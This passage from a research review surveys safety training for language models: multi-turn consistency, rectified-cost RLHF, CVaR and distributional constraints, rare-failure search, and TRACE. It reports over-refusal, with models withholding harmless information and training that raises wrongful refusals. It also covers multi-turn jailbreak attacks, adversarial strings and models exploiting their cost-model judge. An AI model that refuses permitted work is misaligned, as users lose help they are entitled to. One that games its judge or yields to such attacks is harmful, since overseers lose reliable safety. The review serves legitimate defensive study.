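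Zheng, Morgan and colleagues tested 14 models on 5,970 simulated conversations of this kind in *Useless but Safe?* (April 2026). For each request, they drew up a checklist of harmless information that would meet the user's real need. The first replies supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of it, depending on the model. By the end of the conversation, the models had supplied 37.0% to 75.2% if the user explained their purpose, and 15.3% to 49.6% if the user only objected, reworded the request or stalled.

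Length can't explain the gap between the two kinds of conversation. Longer conversations have an advantage because information counts whichever turn it comes in, but both kinds ran for 4 to 12 turns. Replies scored 16.4 points above the model's average when the user explained their purpose, and 7.1 points below it when the user complained without adding new information.

The extra help came with more harmful replies. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the worst reply in a conversation was 0.6 to 2.4 points more harmful than the first when users explained themselves, compared with 0.2 to 1.8 points when they didn't. The test was designed to include only honest users, but an attacker could give the same explanation.

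Sometimes the relevant change is a physical fact. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, a benchmark from November, wrote 195 everyday conversations with photographs, each three or four turns long. In one, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to slice tomatoes on it. The board looks empty in the new photograph, but nobody has said that it is clean. Claude Opus 5.5 handled the risk properly in 92.7% of the conversations and GPT-6 Sol in 92.5%, while the small model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct managed only 2.9%. (Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, which may have helped its score.)

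A model could do well on such a test by warning about everything. To check for this, Deng and colleagues kept the final request the same and changed whether the earlier risk had been dealt with. All four models they tested more often advised the user to go ahead when the risk had been dealt with. A model that gave the same warning both times would be more consistent but less useful.

Training could include both kinds of example. When a user only repeats a request or complains, the target would be the original answer. The target would change when the user says they have washed the board. The function φ proposed by Pres and colleagues allows for this, but someone has to decide which changes matter, and claims the model can't verify are the hardest to classify.

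Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues trained models for consistency across turns. Most of the direct evidence that such training works in a long conversation comes from the rejection test, where the right response was to ignore what the user said. Gautam and colleagues didn't check whether the model would still change its answer if the user gave a good reason. Their training, like the other methods here, minimises an average loss, which can be low even if a few replies are very bad. Other objectives give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

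## Can training target the worst response instead of the average one?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes replies, a second model scores them based on what people tend to prefer, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Safe RLHF, a widely used version from 2023, gives each reply two scores: a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. A reply counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, usually zero.

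Suppose three replies have costs of −2, −2 and +1. Their average is −1, so the model meets an average limit of zero even though the third reply is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), because the low costs of safe replies offset the high costs of unsafe ones. They began one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer.

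### Counting only the violations

Their solution is to replace each cost c with the *rectified cost*, max(0, c). The three replies then cost 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. A rectified cost is never negative, so a very safe reply can't cancel an unsafe one, and the average is zero only if every reply is safe. Training maximises

average reward − λ × average of max(0, c),

along with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. The weight λ grows as long as violations remain, up to a cap, and never falls. At each step, safe replies train the model only to be more helpful, while unsafe replies also train it to reduce the cost.

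| Model and training | Average cost | Safe replies, cost model | Safe replies, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Rectified cost | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Rectified cost | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama's average harm score well below zero, but 23% of the model's replies were still unsafe. Rectified training left fewer unsafe replies than Safe RLHF on both models. It also slightly raised their helpfulness scores, while Safe RLHF slightly lowered them.

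The cost model in the third column also supplied the training signal, so the trained models may have learned to exploit its mistakes. GPT-4 found many more unsafe replies, although it judged replies to a largely different set of prompts. The rectified cost may also not explain all of the improvement, because Safe RLHF lets λ fall once the average meets the limit. Peng and colleagues tested one reply per prompt, so their results give the rate of unsafe replies but don't show whether the remaining failures would recur if the same prompts were asked again.

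### Training on the worst few per cent

Rectified training treats ten small violations like one that is ten times as bad. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages only the worst cases, which make up a fixed share α of the total. Suppose 97 of 100 replies have a reward of 1 and three have a reward of −10. The average is 0.67. The worst 5% are the three bad replies and two good ones, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is (−30 + 2)/5, or −5.6.

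For training, it helps to write CVaR as

CVaR = maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(0, η − r)],

where r is a reply's reward and η is a cut-off. In the example the best cut-off is 1, which gives 1 − 20 × 0.33 = −5.6. Replies with rewards above the cut-off contribute nothing to the average, so improving them further doesn't help.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025, first presented in 2024) brought CVaR to language models. The method ranks sampled texts by reward. It trains on all of them at first, so that the model learns to do its task as well as avoid toxic text, and later on only the lowest-ranked ones. A developer has to choose α, the fraction of samples that counts as the worst, before training, and changing it means training another model.

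*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that accepts α as a setting. A small network converts α into a blend of several sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the model's size. The model was trained at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at values in between. The table compares it with models trained only on the worst 10% or the worst 90% of replies. One test scores how harmless the replies are, and the other scores how positive the model's film reviews are. Higher is better in every column.

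| Training target | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On harmlessness, training on the worst 10% gave better results even across the worst 80%, with no sign of a trade-off. On film reviews, it improved the worst replies but seemed to make the broader average worse. That drop in the average could easily be chance, since scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. These results come from a model with only 70 million parameters, although Liu and colleagues also tested models of up to 8 billion. They acknowledge that there is no accepted way to choose α.

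Their objective is especially sensitive to occasional failure because it calculates CVaR for each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. In the opening section's example, model A always fails on the same ten prompts out of 100, while model B has a 10% chance of failing on each. If a failure earns −10 and a safe reply earns 1, both models have an average reward of −0.1. At α = 0.1, A still scores −0.1 because the average includes its 90 safe prompts, but B scores −10 because the worst tenth of its replies to every prompt are failures. The objective therefore gives the model that fails predictably a much higher score. If we pooled the replies to all the prompts before taking the worst 10%, both models would score −10.

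### Constraining the whole distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do put the costs for all prompts together. Ideally, they want the new model to be at least as safe as a reference model at every rank: its median cost should be no higher, its 99th-percentile cost should be no higher, and so on. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. They train with a looser one. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of replies don't exceed, they require

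average of w(q) × max(0, Q_reference(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ,

where the weights w(q) set how much each rank matters. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, and putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a version based on CVaR.

This looser condition allows safety compensation to return, because it counts only the ranks where the new model improves. Suppose the reference costs are −1, 0 and 1 and the new ones are −40, 0 and 5. With equal weights, the average improvement is 39/3, or 13, which exceeds the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst cost has risen from 1 to 5. Chittepu and colleagues show that their guarantee holds fully only if no rank gets worse, and report that any worsening usually shrinks towards zero by the end of training.

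They trained Qwen 2.5 3B and used the cost model from training to measure the share of safe replies. The share was 93% with Safe RLHF, 92% with equal weights and 97% with CVaR weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and usually scored lower on helpfulness, but its worst replies were less harmful. Weighting the worst outcomes therefore seems to have helped more than covering the whole distribution. On HarmBench, whose prompts were not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9% and equally harmful on the rest. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the HarmBench difference may be due to chance.

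### Going looking for rare failures

A very rare failure barely changes even CVaR. If a model gets a reward of −10 once in a million replies and 1 otherwise, the average of its worst 10% is 0.9999. Lowering α to one in a million would put all the weight on the failure, but training would have to sample about a million replies to find one such failure.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. As a model improves, it produces fewer bad replies, so training has fewer chances to make them less likely. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find the bad replies that the first could still give. It aims to produce each reply with a probability proportional to

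P(reply) × e^(−βr),

where P is the first model's probability, r is the reward and β controls how strongly to favour bad replies. Suppose the first model gives a reply with a reward of −5 once in 1,000 tries and otherwise gives one with a reward of 1. With β = 1, the second model should give the bad reply about 29% of the time. Training then lowers the first model's probability of the bad replies the second one finds, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside. Importance sampling uses a more failure-prone model in a similar way to measure rare failures.

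In a small demonstration, DistilGPT2 completed the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then made little progress. The new method pushed it much lower without visibly reducing average reward.

The larger experiments trained models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 harmful and ordinary prompts. Reducing bad replies did lower the average reward somewhat (the average includes a penalty for departing from the original model), but for a given average reward, the new method could reach a lower rate of bad replies than the alternatives. On the smaller model, it had this advantage only when bad replies were already rare.

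Because the method has to sample from two models, Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many training updates as the other methods. It did well when training was nearly complete, but in settings where the models were still improving, the other methods, with twice as many updates, did much better. The researchers also expect the search to be harder when the original model rarely misbehaves, which is the case for the models where rare failures matter most. A capable second model would be dangerous if someone stole it, because developers would have trained it to misbehave.

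One of their tests measured whether a failure ever occurred, not how often. They optimised a string of text to make bad replies to each of ten prompts more likely, sampled 1,000 replies to each prompt and counted an attack as successful if any reply was bad. The new method appeared to reduce the attacks' success rate, but ten prompts are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

### Moving to whole conversations

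All the methods so far train on single replies. For agents, one simple change is to have the judge assess the whole run. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge compares full runs, including reasoning and calls to software, so it can penalise an unsafe step even if the final answer looks fine. Each run still gets a single score, which doesn't identify the step that caused the penalty.

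Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, score each turn separately and give more weight to turns where the model is inconsistent. For each conversation, they sample eight versions and have a judge model rate every turn for safety. If V is the variance of a turn's safety ratings and m is their average, then

U = V × e^(−m), and weight = e^U / (sum of e^U over all turns).

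Suppose a conversation has four turns, each rated from 0 to 1. The model is safe in every version of three turns and in half the versions of the other. That turn has V = 0.25 and m = 0.5, so U is 0.15 and its weight is 28%, compared with 24% for each of the other three. The effect is small on this rating scale but can be larger on other scales.

The formula gives extra weight to turns where the model sometimes fails, but not to turns where it always fails. If the model is unsafe at some turn in all eight versions, V and U are both zero, so the turn gets no more weight than one that is always safe. According to the paper, the e^(−m) factor handles this case, but it can't, because it is multiplied by zero. Training also compares the eight versions with one another, so a safety rating that is the same in all of them has no effect. An earlier stage of training, on about 500 examples that are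 mostly refusals, may correct some systematic failures before the weighting begins.

The safety limit in their formulation is an average over turns, and the final reward is a weighted sum, so safe turns can still compensate for an unsafe one. On eight-turn conversations from the SafeMT benchmark, the training reduced the share of unsafe responses from 48.9% to 28.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. This is a per-response rate, not a trajectory failure rate. The main ablation, a test that removes parts of a method, compares the two training stages but not variance weights with equal weights, so we can't tell how much the weighting contributed.

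### TRACE

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that a good score on single replies can't by itself limit the risk in a conversation, a problem they call trajectory fragility. Two models can have the same training loss even though one is unsafe at every turn of some later conversation and the other at none. This is possible because the loss depends only on the prompts in the training set, and a conversation creates inputs that aren't in that set.

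They then work out when training on single prompts would carry over. Let B be the original model's total risk, added up over the positions that the trained model reaches in a conversation. Their bound on the expected number of unsafe responses is

[1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L.

Here ρ is the share of that risk at positions resembling the training examples, Δ measures how far training reduced the risk on those examples, ε allows for differences between the examples and real conversations, and L is any new risk elsewhere. Suppose training cuts the risk on the examples tenfold (Δ = 2.3), ρ is 0.8 and L is zero. With a perfect match (ε = 0), the bound is 28% of B, but with ε = 0.5 it is 42%. If ε is more than half of Δ, the bound does not guarantee any reduction. By the union bound, the same limit applies to the chance of at least one unsafe response. Even a low bound wouldn't prove that training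 had made conversations safer, because B is not the risk in the original model's own conversations.

TRACE itself trains on only 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a rejected one, and no conversations. Its loss has two main parts and a penalty:

- In the safe reply, it gives more weight to tokens that lead towards a refusal. It compares the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. If r_j is how much more likely the original makes token j, on a logarithmic scale, the token's score is G_j = r_j + 0.5 × G_(j+1). In a reply consisting of "I" with r = 2 and "cannot" with r = 3, the scores are 3.5 and 3, so the first word gets credit for the refusal it begins.
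- In the rejected reply, it picks up to ten tokens whose probability has risen most relative to the original model. It tries to suppress those tokens and the model's likeliest alternatives to them.
- The penalty discourages large changes to the model, to protect its other abilities.

The tests used seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapt to the model's replies. An attack counted as successful if any turn was unsafe, so these results measure trajectory failure, unlike those of the other methods. The table gives the average over the seven attacks, with the best of seven other training methods for comparison.

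| Model | Before training | Best other method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 59.9% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

The starting figure for Qwen 3.5 27B is doubtful, because its results on all seven attacks are identical to Llama's to two decimal places. The comparison between training methods doesn't depend on that figure. On Qwen 3.6 27B, all seven other methods made the model more vulnerable in conversation, which supports the argument about fragility.

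After TRACE, more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded against each model, and one attack, X-Teaming, succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen 3.5 9B. The models replied at temperature 0, so the tests provide little evidence of how often a conversation would go wrong by chance if repeated with ordinary sampling.

### Is worst-case training too brittle?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoid limits on individual replies, which they say would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Like Peng and colleagues, they use a rectifier, but they apply it to the average cost instead of to each reply's cost. If three replies have costs of −2, −2 and +1 and the limit is zero, their penalty is max(0, −1), or zero, whereas Peng and colleagues' would be 1/3. Pandit and colleagues' method therefore keeps safety compensation, in which safe replies offset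 unsafe ones.

They state the objection in one sentence and don't test it, but it should be taken seriously because if training depends only on the worst reply, one mistake by the judge can decide what the model learns. A judge that wrongly gives a terrible score to 1% of safe replies will probably do so at least once in a batch of 100 safe replies, and training will then treat a safe reply as the worst one. An average of rectified costs is less sensitive to such mistakes because every violation counts toward it. CVaR lies in between. At α = 0.05, it averages the worst 5% of replies, and the judge's mistakes could make up a fifth of those.

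Cost models sometimes classify safe responses as unsafe. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a user asks for sensitive information from government databases, and the reply is a refusal that describes social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's cost model classified this refusal as unsafe, apparently because of its wording. Training against the worst scores could teach a model to avoid such refusals. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time, but the remaining 8% is still a larger share than the worst-scoring 5% of responses that training might target.

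*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) trains a model on new material while requiring most of its safety examples to stay below a chosen level of deterioration. A limit on average deterioration is weaker. If that limit is 0.1 and a deterioration of 1 is unacceptable, up to 10% of the examples could reach 1. Allowing a few exceptions means that a mislabelled example needn't dominate training, but the exceptions could be the most dangerous failures.

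Constraints on every training example may also fail to generalise to new ones. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) requires a high probability of refusal for each unsafe prompt and a low one for each safe prompt. These constraints did not generalise from the first dataset, so the researchers built the training set from a larger collection of 330,000 labelled examples. With TRACE, raising the number of targeted tokens from 10 to 20 increased the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 27.1% to 46.6%.

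Stricter training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. TRACE raised Llama's refusal rate on safe prompts from 5.5% to 17.2%. A milder setting lowered this to 12.2%, and 31.3% of attacks succeeded on average. Another method, W-DOOR, refused about as many safe prompts (11.8%), but 59.3% of attacks succeeded against it, so TRACE's extra safety doesn't come only from refusing more. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where wrongful refusals fell from 8.5% to 7.5% on one test and from 17.0% to 12.8% on another.

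Developers can also set a limit on refusals directly. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets one limit on harmful help and another on refusals of harmless requests. The scorer doesn't judge whether the prompt is harmful, because it would often flag harmless requests and could teach a model to refuse everything. Both limits apply to averages, but a developer could keep the refusal limit and replace the other with a limit on the worst replies.

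The judge remains a problem in testing as well as training. Li and colleagues report that their judges' labels were sometimes inconsistent. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several replies to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, but Liu's team hasn't done this yet.
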